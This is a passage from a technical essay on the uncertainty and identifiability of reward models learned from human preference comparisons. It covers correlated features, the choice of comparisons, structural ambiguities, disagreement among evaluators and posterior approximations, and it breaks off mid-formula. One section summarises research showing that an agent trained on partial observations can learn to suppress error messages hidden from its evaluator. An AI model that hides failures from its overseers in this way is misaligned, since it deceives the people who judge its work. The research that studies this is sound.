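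Uncertainty about individual scores is a poor guide to uncertainty about the comparison between them. *RewardUQ* computes a separate confidence interval for each response and counts a prediction as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. For example, the scores of two responses with quality and length of (3, 2) and (2, 1) have standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.44, but the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.10 because their errors are nearly the same. The separate intervals can therefore overlap widely even when the comparison is almost certain.

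A head fitted to such data may encode the wrong preference even if the raters' preferences are simple. Suppose they care only about quality, with true weights of 0.4 on quality and 0 on length, which keeps their choices fairly even. If we repeatedly collected 400 new comparisons and fitted a head to each set, roughly a third of the heads would give length more weight than quality. All of the heads would recover the sum of the weights well and predict ordinary pairs about equally well.

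These figures assume the comparisons are near-even, which requires θ₁ + θ₂ to be close to zero. Averaging over the whole prior lowers the conditional information from 2.31 to about 2.0 nats, because many settings of the weights make the outcomes predictable. *RewardUQ* avoids the dependence on θ by leaving out the factor p(1 − p), following earlier work. An active-learning system, which chooses new comparisons as it goes, can then update the matrix without recomputing every term. But leaving out the factor overstates the information in each comparison at least fourfold. In the example, the precision of d would be 9 instead of 3. *RewardUQ* multiplies its uncertainty estimates by an adjustable factor, which can correct the overall scale but not the balance between the data and the prior.

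### Comparisons that separate the two features

Suppose the developers can collect 40 more labels. They could label more pairs like the old ones, or look for pairs in which one answer is one unit better and the other is one unit longer, so that Δφ = (1, −1). The squared feature differences in such a pair add up to 2, which is also the average for the old pairs, so the new pairs are no further apart. If the new outcomes are again near-even, the results are as follows.

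| Data | Conditional information per weight (nats) | Marginal information per weight (nats) | Pair dependence (nats) | Precision of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 original comparisons | 2.31 | 0.89 | 1.42 | 3 |
| 40 more of the same kind | 2.35 | 0.92 | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| 40 with Δφ = (1, −1) | 2.35 | 1.86 | 0.50 | 23 |

Conditional information rises by the same small amount in both cases, so it would give an analyst planning data collection no reason to prefer either. Marginal information doubles with the separating pairs but hardly changes with the original kind. The 40 separating pairs also reduce the share of fitted heads that favour length from about a third to about a tenth. Matching their effect on d would take 4,000 comparisons of the original kind.

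The ratio of 100 to 1 comes from the extreme correlation. An ordinary comparison adds (1 − r)/4 to the precision of d on average, where r is the correlation between the feature differences, while a separating comparison adds ½. The ratio is therefore 2/(1 − r), which is 20 at a correlation of 0.9 and 2 when the features are uncorrelated. It also depends on raters being evenly split between the two answers. If they pick the better, shorter answer 88% of the time, each separating comparison adds 0.21 instead of 0.5.

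Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse almost the same situation, with two normally distributed features and a reward that is a weighted average of them. The features favour different responses in a share ½ − arcsin(r)/π of pairs, where r is the correlation between the features. This share is half at a correlation of 0, 14% at 0.9 and about 6% at 0.98. Quality and length would therefore favour different responses in about 26 of the 400 pairs in the example, mostly by a small margin.

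Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested the effect on real text. They used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that includes scores for how truthful each response is and how well it follows instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and labelled pairs accordingly. They then drew training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two responses correlated with the difference in instruction following. The reward models were trained on fixed Llama 3 8B representations of the text and had no access to the scores. The test pairs came either from the same distribution as the training pairs or only from cases where the two scores favoured different responses.

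| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the scores conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Correlation explains only part of the final 9.8-point gap. Conflicting pairs were 4.8 points harder even for the model trained at zero correlation, probably because the two scores partly cancel and leave a smaller reward difference. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on similar pairs and 6.7 points on conflicting ones, so an ordinary test set would have missed most of the damage. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, and at that level the formula above implies that a separating pair is worth about five ordinary ones.

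Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in only one factor. In the two-feature example, 40 pairs that differ by one unit in length alone would reduce the variance of d from 0.333 to 0.127, compared with 0.043 for the opposed pairs. Either kind would reduce the variance much more than adding pairs like the existing ones. Single-factor pairs are hard to produce because they require a language model that can change one property of a text and leave the rest alone. The lengthened legal answers in *JudgmentBench* had the same problem.

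Developers don't have to name the features in advance if they have a posterior. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a reward model, about 512 weights, and uses the resulting posterior to choose which responses people should compare. One of its rules pairs the current best response with the candidate against which its win probability is most uncertain. In the two-feature example, that would favour candidates that trade quality against length. On a two-dimensional optimization problem, however, the method reached the optimum with the fewest comparisons when it gave equal weight to uncertainty and to the candidate's chance of being good. The aim was to find the best option, which doesn't require learning every weight.

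Classical experimental design offers several ways to score a whole set of comparisons. D-optimal design, which Liu and colleagues describe for reward models, maximizes the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix. When that matrix is Λ, half the increase in the logarithm is the additional information about all the weights together, which is 1.02 nats for the 40 separating pairs and 0.08 nats for 40 ordinary ones. E-optimal design maximizes the smallest eigenvalue, so it concentrates on what *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) calls "the worst-informed direction". Both criteria depend on θ through p(1 − p), so the best set of comparisons depends on the weights they are meant to estimate.

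Neither criterion considers whether a direction matters for the language model that developers will train. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive one that does. They study direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. With n comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by an amount proportional to

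(1/n) tr(F Σ⁻¹),

where Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the chosen comparisons, F describes how the features vary among the responses that the best model would write, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. (They use a generalised inverse that leaves out the directions no comparison could identify.) They prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times this quantity and, on average over a prior, at least another constant times it.

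According to the formula, how much the ambiguity between length and quality matters depends on how the two features vary together in the best model's responses. In the example, Σ has variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. If quality and length have the same correlation in the best model's responses, the trace is 2, and s and d contribute equally. The large uncertainty about d matters little because the responses differ little along it. If the two features vary independently in those responses, the trace rises to 50.5, of which d contributes 50. The same preference data can therefore be adequate for a language model whose good answers are always long and poor for one that can also write good short answers.

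In simulations with 12 features and 16 candidate responses for each of 200 prompts, choosing comparisons by this criterion reduced the shortfall by 4–44% relative to one earlier selection method and by 58–61% relative to another. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in a public dataset. The judge, GPT-4.1, preferred answers from the model trained on selected pairs more often than answers from a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. These experiments support choosing pairs by their geometry, but they don't show which features the chosen pairs separated.

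Sometimes an analyst can merge the correlated features instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) infers a reward function from people's typing. Two of its features, effort and smoothness, had a correlation of 1.000 in typical contexts, and the fitted model split the weight between them almost arbitrarily. The weight on a third feature, speed, had the unexpected sign for 17.6% of the subjects. After the study merged effort and smoothness, 77% of the subjects had the expected sign and 23% did not, so the merger did not clearly fix the problem. For a reward model, merging quality and length would give a well-identified weight on their sum, but it would also build in the assumption that the two always go together, so it couldn't show which of them the raters value.

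### What pairwise scores miss

High pair dependence is a useful warning, but its absence does not rule out a problem. Switching to the eigenvector combinations, here s and d, removes all the pair dependence, as it did in the cubic model. The precision matrix becomes [[199, 0], [0, 3]], and the scores are 2.65 nats for s and 0.55 nats for d. The reward model is unchanged, and its prediction for a better but shorter answer is as uncertain as before.

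This matters more for reward heads than for engineering models, because a reward head's features are entries in a hidden layer of a neural network and their coordinates have no physical meaning. Applying the same rotation to every feature vector and to the weights changes neither the rewards nor the prior, since λI is the same in all directions. The pair scores could therefore be high or low depending on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues of Λ or the total information, which is 3.20 nats here. It also doesn't change the variance of a predicted reward difference, so it is safer to report uncertainty about particular pairs of responses than about particular weights.

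Rescaling the features while keeping the prior fixed changes even the eigenvalues. Suppose the analyst measures length in units ten times as large, so differences in length have a standard deviation of 0.1, and keeps λ = 1. The matrix becomes [[101, 9.8], [9.8, 2]]. The marginal information about the weight on quality rises from 0.89 to 1.98 nats, although the comparisons are the same. The new prior assumes that a given difference in length affects reward a tenth as much as under the old prior, and this assumption is the main reason the posterior attributes reward to quality rather than length. When a fitted posterior appears to separate two highly correlated features, the analyst needs to check whether the separation comes from the data or the scaling.

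Pair scores missed the feature made from 100 others, and they can miss an ambiguity in ordinary comparisons in the same way. An example is 100 responses to one prompt, each with its own reward parameter, which is the simplest case that Han and colleagues treat. Raters compare every pair four times, making 19,800 comparisons with near-even results, and λ = 1. Each diagonal entry of Λ is then 100 and every other entry is −1. The correlation ρ for any pair is 0.01, so the pair dependence is about 0.00005 nats, too small to notice in a table of 4,950 such values.

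Yet the comparisons give no information about the overall level of the rewards, because adding the same amount to all 100 changes no prediction. The sum of the rewards has a standard deviation of 10 both before and after the 19,800 comparisons. This is hard to see from the individual parameters, which each have fairly high scores of 2.30 nats of conditional and 1.96 nats of marginal information. The gap of 0.34 nats is due to each parameter's dependence on the other 99 together, and the 99 pair scores add up to only 0.005. The problem is clear from the eigenvalues, since 99 of them equal 101 and the remaining one is 1, the same as under the prior.

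The open direction is harmless here because the common level of the scores does not affect which response is best. But the same matrix could arise in a reward head with 100 features whose differences always sum to zero in the training pairs, and there the open direction could do harm. If a new response were 0.1 higher than its rival on every feature, the prior alone would determine the difference in their scores, which would have a standard deviation of 1.

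### The information budget

The labels can also reveal only a limited amount in total. A choice between two responses has an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so 1,000 choices carry at most 693 nats about the weights. With independent priors, the marginal information about the individual weights adds up to at most this total. For a head with 4,096 weights, that is at most 0.17 nats per weight on average, enough to reduce a standard deviation by about 16%. This limit doesn't apply to conditional scores, which count shared information repeatedly.

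The number of comparisons sets a separate limit. Each comparison adds precision along one direction, so 1,000 comparisons can cover at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions. In at least 3,096 directions, the posterior is identical to the prior. These uncovered directions matter only if the responses that the model later scores differ from one another along them.

The budget can be used to check the closed forms. Suppose that the 4,096 feature differences are independent with variance 1, that λ = 1, and that the analyst sets p(1 − p) to ¼ for all 1,000 comparisons. The formula for the total information then gives about 3,400 nats, nearly five times the maximum. The error comes from assuming that the choices are near-even. With so many features, this prior implies reward differences with a standard deviation of 64, so the outcome of almost every choice would be nearly certain and p(1 − p) would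 be close to zero. For a head of realistic size, it is essential to average over the prior and to choose one that implies plausible reward differences.

Preference datasets usually have many more than 1,000 pairs. *RewardUQ* trains its models on three datasets, which have about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. Even the smallest could in principle provide 10.5 nats per weight and cover all 4,096 dimensions. But real labels provide far less information than the maximum when they repeat one another. The 400 comparisons of length and quality could have provided 277 nats but provided 3.2, of which only 0.55 concerned the difference between the two weights.

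## Which ambiguities remain however many comparisons are collected?

Better-chosen comparisons would shrink the ambiguity left by the 400 comparisons of length and quality, but no set of comparisons can shrink a structural ambiguity, because several reward functions give exactly the same choice probabilities. Whether this matters depends on what developers do with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a test for it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be what unlimited data would show if R were the true reward, and g(R) what the developers want to compute from R, usually the optimal policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means its distribution over responses. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

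### Constants, symmetries and scale

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't detect a constant c(x) added to every score for that prompt. Written out in full, the optimal policy under the Kullback–Leibler penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator by exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the policy stays the same. Best-of-n selection doesn't change either. The constant does matter if developers compare scores across prompts, for example by discarding every answer that scores below 2. Pairwise data give zero nats about it, as with the sum of the 100 rewards in the earlier example.

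Weight symmetries, such as swapping two neurons or rescaling one, are harmless because they leave every score unchanged. For example, if a neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, as in many networks, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on the reward. These symmetries still affect the information measures, since more data keep raising the conditional information about each weight while the marginal information levels off. For a layer of ten interchangeable neurons, 15.1 nats of uncertainty about their order (the logarithm of the number of orderings) remain however much data is collected. An analyst therefore also has to check whether the scores vary.

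The Bradley–Terry model identifies the scale of the reward, because each win rate implies a particular difference in reward, but only if evaluators' choices have exactly the noise of the standard logistic function. If the win probability is σ(k(r₁ − r₂)) with k unknown, the data determine only the product of k and the reward. In the formula for the policy, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so developers who tune β by looking at the resulting model can correct for an unknown scale.

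But a single β can correct only a single scale. Suppose evaluators' choices are noisier on legal questions than on cooking questions, so that k is half as large for legal questions. For the same difference in quality, a standard reward model then learns a reward gap half as large between legal answers as between cooking answers, and training shifts the language model less on legal questions. This changes the policy even though the best answer to each question stays the same.

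### Tasks with many steps

Skalse and colleagues study an agent that takes a series of actions and earns a reward for each move from one state to another. The return of a trajectory, meaning a complete series of moves, is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. Evaluators compare trajectories, and the probability of each choice is a logistic function of the difference in return. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all possible trajectories do not constrain the reward on moves the agent can never reach, and that on all other moves the comparisons determine the reward up to a change called potential shaping.

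Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number. Along a trajectory, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The later terms cancel too, so the return changes only by −Φ(s₀). Φ has to be equal at all starting states for every return to shift by the same amount, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

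A language model that writes one token at a time fits this description. Comparisons of finished responses can't show which token earned the reward, but training the model doesn't require knowing this. If evaluators only compare responses to the same prompt, Φ can also differ between prompts, which gives the constant c(x) again. An information measure would indicate poor identifiability for the rewards of single tokens, but for whole responses it could indicate that the data determine the reward differences well.

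Noisy comparisons can provide more information than noiseless ones. With logistic noise, the win rate shows how far apart two returns are, and Skalse and colleagues find that this is enough to compute an optimal policy. Noiseless choices show only the order of the returns, which is not always enough. Knox and colleagues demonstrate this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose, where a loss is worth −10. The gamble is better on average if a win is worth 11, but the safe action is better if a win is worth 9. In both cases, an evaluator who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so no number of these comparisons can determine which action is optimal.

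Logistic noise removes this ambiguity in theory but hardly in practice. Evaluators would pick the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Such predictable choices provide almost no information, so the ambiguity is still a practical problem, though no longer a structural one.

Knox and colleagues prove two other failures that occur even with noise. Both concern evaluators who compare segments of equal length and judge them by their summed rewards. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of these comparisons, but it can change the optimal policy if the agent's actions affect how long the task lasts. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best policy is to reach the exit quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the best policy becomes avoiding the exit forever. Knox and colleagues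 report that in their grid-world experiments, models fitted to summed rewards performed catastrophically on tasks of this kind unless they added a stopgap fix.

This doesn't contradict the result of Skalse and colleagues, whose evaluators also compare complete trajectories that end at different times. Someone who prefers a two-step escape to a five-step one has shown that extra steps count against a trajectory. The failure matters for chat assistants because a developer might train one to maximize the sum of its scores over a conversation. Comparisons of single replies don't determine the per-prompt constant, and a higher constant rewards longer conversations. The constant is therefore harmless only when training treats each response separately.

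The remaining ambiguity is in the discount factor, γ, which comparisons of single steps cannot determine. Suppose one action earns 1 now, and another earns nothing now but 2 at the next step. The second is better if γ = 0.9, and the first is better if γ = 0.4, but comparisons of single steps are the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use segments of length one. The discount factor has no effect when each response is a separate task, but it matters once training covers several turns.

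Knox and colleagues propose a different model of the evaluator, in which the probability of a choice depends on regret, or how far a segment's actions fall short of optimal ones. They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, even without noise. Optimal segments have zero regret and rank above all others, so the ranking shows which actions are optimal. The proof therefore depends on evaluators who can recognise optimal behaviour, and Knox and colleagues accept that people with less expertise will be less able to do this. In a delivery game, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than a model based on summed reward. However, the players could see the whole grid, and judging a long legal or technical answer is much harder.

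All of these guarantees depend on the agent acting in the same environment in which developers learned the reward. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and the data show only that its average reward is 1. The outcomes could have rewards of 1 and 1, or 10 and −8. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely after deployment, the average stays at 1 in the first case but rises to 8.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that with such data, which include demonstrations of optimal behaviour, the learned reward can take any average value wherever the outcome probabilities have changed. Comparisons of observed outcomes are safer because they would distinguish the two cases, but they still don't determine the reward for moves that were impossible during training and become possible later.

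### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator who reads an agent's summary may not know what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an evaluator who sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events s produced it. The evaluator then compares expected returns under that belief. If G is the vector of true returns and the matrix **B** holds the beliefs, the comparisons depend on G only through the product **B**G.

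Lang and colleagues prove that even someone who knows **B** exactly and has unlimited comparisons can determine G only up to a constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity:

ker **B** ∩ im Γ.

The kernel, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes. The image, im Γ, contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. A change must be in both to be undetectable. The ambiguity is a linear subspace, so any multiple of an undetectable change is also undetectable.

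In one example, an agent installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 4 for a success without suppression and 2 for a success with it give the same average as values of 0 and 6. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors even though the developers modelled the evaluator correctly. Potential shaping never has this effect, because it doesn't change the optimal policy.

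In another example, the agent installs a software package and can choose a longer log, which the evaluator dislikes reading. The default log is empty both when the installation succeeds and when the agent skips it. The evaluator again can't tell two histories apart, but here no ambiguity remains. The kernel contains only one kind of change that could create ambiguity, and no assignment of rewards to individual states produces it. The assumption that rewards are assigned to individual states makes up for the information missing from the observations, so the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

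Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators, using two settings of the beliefs for each. Standard training, which treats the evaluator as seeing everything, missed the optimal policy in all four cases, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that an ambiguity remained. They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Applying this approach to real evaluators is difficult, since developers would need to know what each person believes, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

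If the likelihood models the evaluator's beliefs correctly, an information measure gives zero nats for every direction in the ambiguity. The measure does not reveal the ambiguity under the standard likelihood, because the posterior narrows around how good each history looks to the evaluator instead of the true return.

### Disagreement among evaluators

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people. *Position* argues that no amount of pooled data can reveal both the make-up of the subgroups and what each subgroup prefers. In its demonstration, two subgroups had opposed preferences over five attributes, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices had weights near zero. The model's mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled preferences but 0.06–0.07 for the preferences within each subgroup, or typical errors of about 9 and 25 percentage points. In a second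 experiment, the ratio of the two errors rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups became more different.

Even with one attribute, pooled comparisons can leave the size of evaluators' weights ambiguous. Suppose half the evaluators have a weight of +2 and half have −2. The first group chooses the response with more of the attribute 88% of the time and the second group 12%, so the pooled rate is 50%. Weights of +1 and −1 give 73% and 27%, which also average to 50%. If an analyst assumes two equal groups and gives each weight a standard normal prior, they can learn from unlimited comparisons at 50% that the weights are opposite, but not how large they are. The standard deviation of each weight falls only from 1 to about 0.8.

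But the claim in *Position* is too general. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that pooled pairwise choices among at least five items identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups, including their relative sizes, except for which group is labeled first. Four items are not enough because the mixture then has seven free parameters and there are only six pairs to compare. With five items, there are nine parameters and ten pairs.

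The theorem holds "generically", meaning for all but a vanishingly small share of possible parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe one exception, in which the groups are equally large and have exactly opposite preferences, so that every pair splits evenly. If the groups are instead 60% and 40% of the evaluators, the mixture can be detected because the pooled win rate levels off at 60% as the difference between two responses grows, whereas a single Bradley–Terry model would predict a rate approaching 100%.

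The near-zero weights in *Position* suggest that its subgroups are close to the exception. The ambiguity there is probably practical rather than structural, but resolving it could still take an enormous dataset. Zhang and colleagues also assume that there are exactly two groups and that the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* concludes, more pessimistically, that binary comparisons can't identify users' hidden preferences when there are unlimited users but limited data from each. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, because each ranking contains several choices by the same person and so, unlike anonymous pairs, shows which preferences go together.

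An even split on a single question may come from two firm camps, from people who choose at random, or from people who would have preferred not to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous binary choices identify only the average preference. Asking the same evaluators again identifies persistent disagreement, because members of firm camps repeat their answers while random choosers do so only half the time. Letting evaluators abstain identifies the share who have no binary preference. Asking 500 people twice can therefore be more useful than asking 1,000 people once.

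### Learned variances and signed trust

Some reward models add parameters to represent disagreement or unreliable evaluators, and these can create ambiguities that the simpler model doesn't have. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of preferring the first response is

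Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves this unchanged, so pairwise data can't say whether a standard deviation of 2 is large or small. The multiplier can even differ between prompts if nobody compares responses across them. The ranking of responses by mean reward stays the same, but the reward gaps change by different amounts on different prompts, and no single β corrects for that.

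Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with anchors, which are judgements of whether a single response exceeds a fixed standard. Two standards, τ₁ and τ₂, are enough. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response exceeds them, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal distribution, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, if a response exceeds a standard of 0 in 84% of judgements and a standard of 1 in 50%, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. Anchors also fix the constant c(x), because they refer to an absolute level.

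In simulations, the anchored model recovered both the means and the variances, while models trained only on preferences did not. It also improved reward modelling and later training on four real datasets. For those datasets, however, the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, and Fang and colleagues set the standards at quantiles of those models' scores. The labels therefore fix the level and scale to the judge's, which may differ from those of the people who gave the preferences.

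The ambiguity is more dangerous in models that learn how far to trust each evaluator, because two reward functions that favour opposite behaviour can fit the data equally well. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give evaluator k a trust value αₖ and set the probability that they choose option 1 over option 2 to σ(αₖ(R₁ − R₂)). A negative trust value means that the evaluator systematically prefers the worse option, so the model can still learn from them by reversing their labels. But reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the evaluators' comparisons overlap sufficiently and the largest trust value has magnitude 1, the data determine the reward up to an additive constant and this sign.

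The method usually finds the right sign because it starts with equal trust in every evaluator and a reward of zero, which lets the majority determine the initial direction. It chose correctly in all 200 runs with three reliable evaluators and one adversarial one, and wrongly in all 200 runs with one reliable evaluator and three adversarial ones. When it started from a large random reward instead, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs with the reliable majority. Both signs have the same likelihood, so the choice depends on the starting point and the assumption that most evaluators are reliable. If the developers knew that one particular evaluator was reliable, they could determine the sign.

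An information measure that averages over the whole posterior would show that 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the sign remain, the same as for a coin toss. The Laplace approximation would miss this uncertainty because it describes only one of the two peaks, and that peak can be very narrow.

### Errors in the likelihood

The information measures compare parameter values under an assumed formula for p(y | θ), so they can find only the ambiguities that the formula allows. Suppose 1,000 comparisons come from the two equal camps with weights of +2 and −2, and an analyst fits one Bradley–Terry weight with a standard normal prior. The camps cancel out and the choices split evenly, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum of ¼ and the posterior precision is 251, the highest this model can give for 1,000 comparisons. The analyst would report a weight of 0 ± 0.06 and an information gain of 2.76 nats. This estimate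 is precise but matches neither camp, and more comparisons would only narrow it further around 0.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the same kind of assumption, and that human choices are unlikely to follow the assumed process perfectly. A broader likelihood can turn a hidden error into an ambiguity that the measures detect, as it does when the analyst allows for two camps. But analysts can't keep broadening the likelihood indefinitely, because they can't learn both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions, as Lang and colleagues note from earlier work. Developers can test some of those assumptions with other kinds of data. For instance, they could check whether evaluators missed something by showing them the complete record for a sample of comparisons and counting how many choices change.

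## Can the posterior of a large reward model be estimated?

Even with the right likelihood, an analyst has to compute the posterior, and the simulation method of Bhola and Duraisamy scales badly. A reward head with 4,096 weights has about 8.4 million pairs of weights. With 12,000 outer draws, as in the methane experiment, and a grid of ten points per axis, estimating the dependence within a single pair takes about 1.5 million evaluations of the likelihood. With five points per axis, it still takes 432,000. Each evaluation covers the whole preference dataset.

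If the features are fixed, a large computer could score every pair of weights, because changing two weights changes only two terms in each reward difference. But pair scores don't detect when changes in many weights offset one another. Computing the marginal information about one weight requires integrating over the other 4,095, and a grid with five points per axis would have about 10²⁸⁶² points. If developers also train the lower layers, a model with 9 billion weights has about 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and each evaluation requires running the network on every response in the dataset.

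Practical methods therefore approximate the whole posterior at once and derive the measures from the approximation. All of them leave out some directions. An omitted direction can then look either uncertain or exactly known, and the difference matters for identifiability.

### Laplace approximations for heads and adapters

The Laplace approximation takes little compute for a linear head. The precision matrix has 16.8 million entries, and a computer can invert it in seconds to obtain all the information measures. For 9 billion weights, the matrix would take up over 300 million terabytes. Cercola and colleagues add that computing the curvature takes a full pass over a dataset that grows during training, and that the result may have negative eigenvalues, which no precision matrix can have. They therefore compute the exact matrix for the last layer only.

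In their language-model experiment, this left out more than 99.99% of the trained weights. They trained the last two layers of a small reward model, about 6 million weights, but the posterior covered only the 512 or so in the head. All the other weights have zero variance in this posterior, however little the data constrain them.

Accuracy on new pairs was 58–60% when the posterior guided the choice of 1,400 comparisons and 56% when the choice was random. Another reward model supplied the labels. In a single longer run with 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for random choice, but that setting gave no weight to predictive uncertainty when picking the second response of each pair. These results support using the method to choose comparisons, but they don't show that the posterior had the right width.

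Low-rank adapters extend the approximation to the rest of the network. Developers keep each original weight matrix fixed and add to it the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the Laplace method for adapters and used it on about 6 million adapter weights in total. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied the method to a reward model, giving each response a normal distribution of rewards centred on the original score. It also proposed penalising uncertain rewards.

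The method treats the reward as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. In the notation of *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), the variance of an output is

JΣJᵀ, with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹,

where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, F is the Fisher information matrix and λ is the prior precision. For a comparison, J is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, so it takes the place of Δφ. If a small change in the weights leaves every reward the same, J is zero along that direction, and the direction adds nothing to the predicted variance. Harmless weight symmetries therefore don't inflate the uncertainty about rewards.

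A full Fisher information matrix for 6 million weights would still take up 144 terabytes. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of computing a separate block for each layer and approximating it with two much smaller matrices. This sets the entries that link different layers to zero, so the posterior can't show that a change in one layer may offset a change in another. The posterior also becomes too narrow, because each layer's weights get the variance they would have if all the other layers were known.

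This can hide the kind of ambiguity that an identifiability analysis is meant to detect. Suppose that the weights on quality and length in the earlier example belonged to different layers. Replacing the entry of 98 with zero would lower the standard deviation of each weight from 0.41 to 0.10 and raise the precision of their difference from 3 to 101. The mean-field approximation, which treats all weights as independent, makes the same error for every pair of weights.

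### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The standard deviation of their rewards is used as the estimate of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tests an ensemble of 20 small network heads on shared features and an ensemble of eight adapters, each with its own head. The rewards of two members can differ by a constant without affecting any comparison. This difference would look like disagreement, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps the rewards centred near zero.

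It also has an optional penalty that pulls each member towards its own random starting point. For linear heads, one can calculate how well the resulting spread matches the posterior. In the example of 400 comparisons, if each starting point is drawn from the prior and the penalty has the strength of that prior, the members have a standard deviation of 0.33 along θ₁ − θ₂ (scaled as before), compared with 0.58 for the posterior. Along θ₁ + θ₂, they have 0.005 instead of 0.07. The ensemble shows which direction is less certain but understates the uncertainty in both, because all its members are trained on the same labels. Training each member on its own random sample of the comparisons adds roughly the missing variance.

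Without the pull towards different starting points, linear heads trained to convergence on these 400 comparisons would all reach the same weights. Their disagreement would be zero in every direction, even the one that the data hardly constrain. Heads with hidden layers can still reach different weights because their loss has many minima, but then the spread depends on the training procedure as well as on the data. For some base models, the search for the best settings in *RewardUQ* chose a strength of zero for this pull.

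The number of members also limits what an ensemble can measure. Twenty linear heads differ along at most 19 directions, so in a 4,096-dimensional space their covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 4,077 dimensions. This matters less for one chosen pair of responses, since 20 independent draws estimate a standard deviation to within about 16%, and eight draws to within about 27%. An ensemble can therefore measure the uncertainty about a given comparison but can't be used to search all directions for the most uncertain one. Its advantage over the Laplace approximation is that its members can reach separate peaks of the posterior, and members with their own adapters can also have different features.

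### Filtering in a subspace

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let all the weights of a network vary, but only in a few directions. They write the weights as

θ = Az + θ*,
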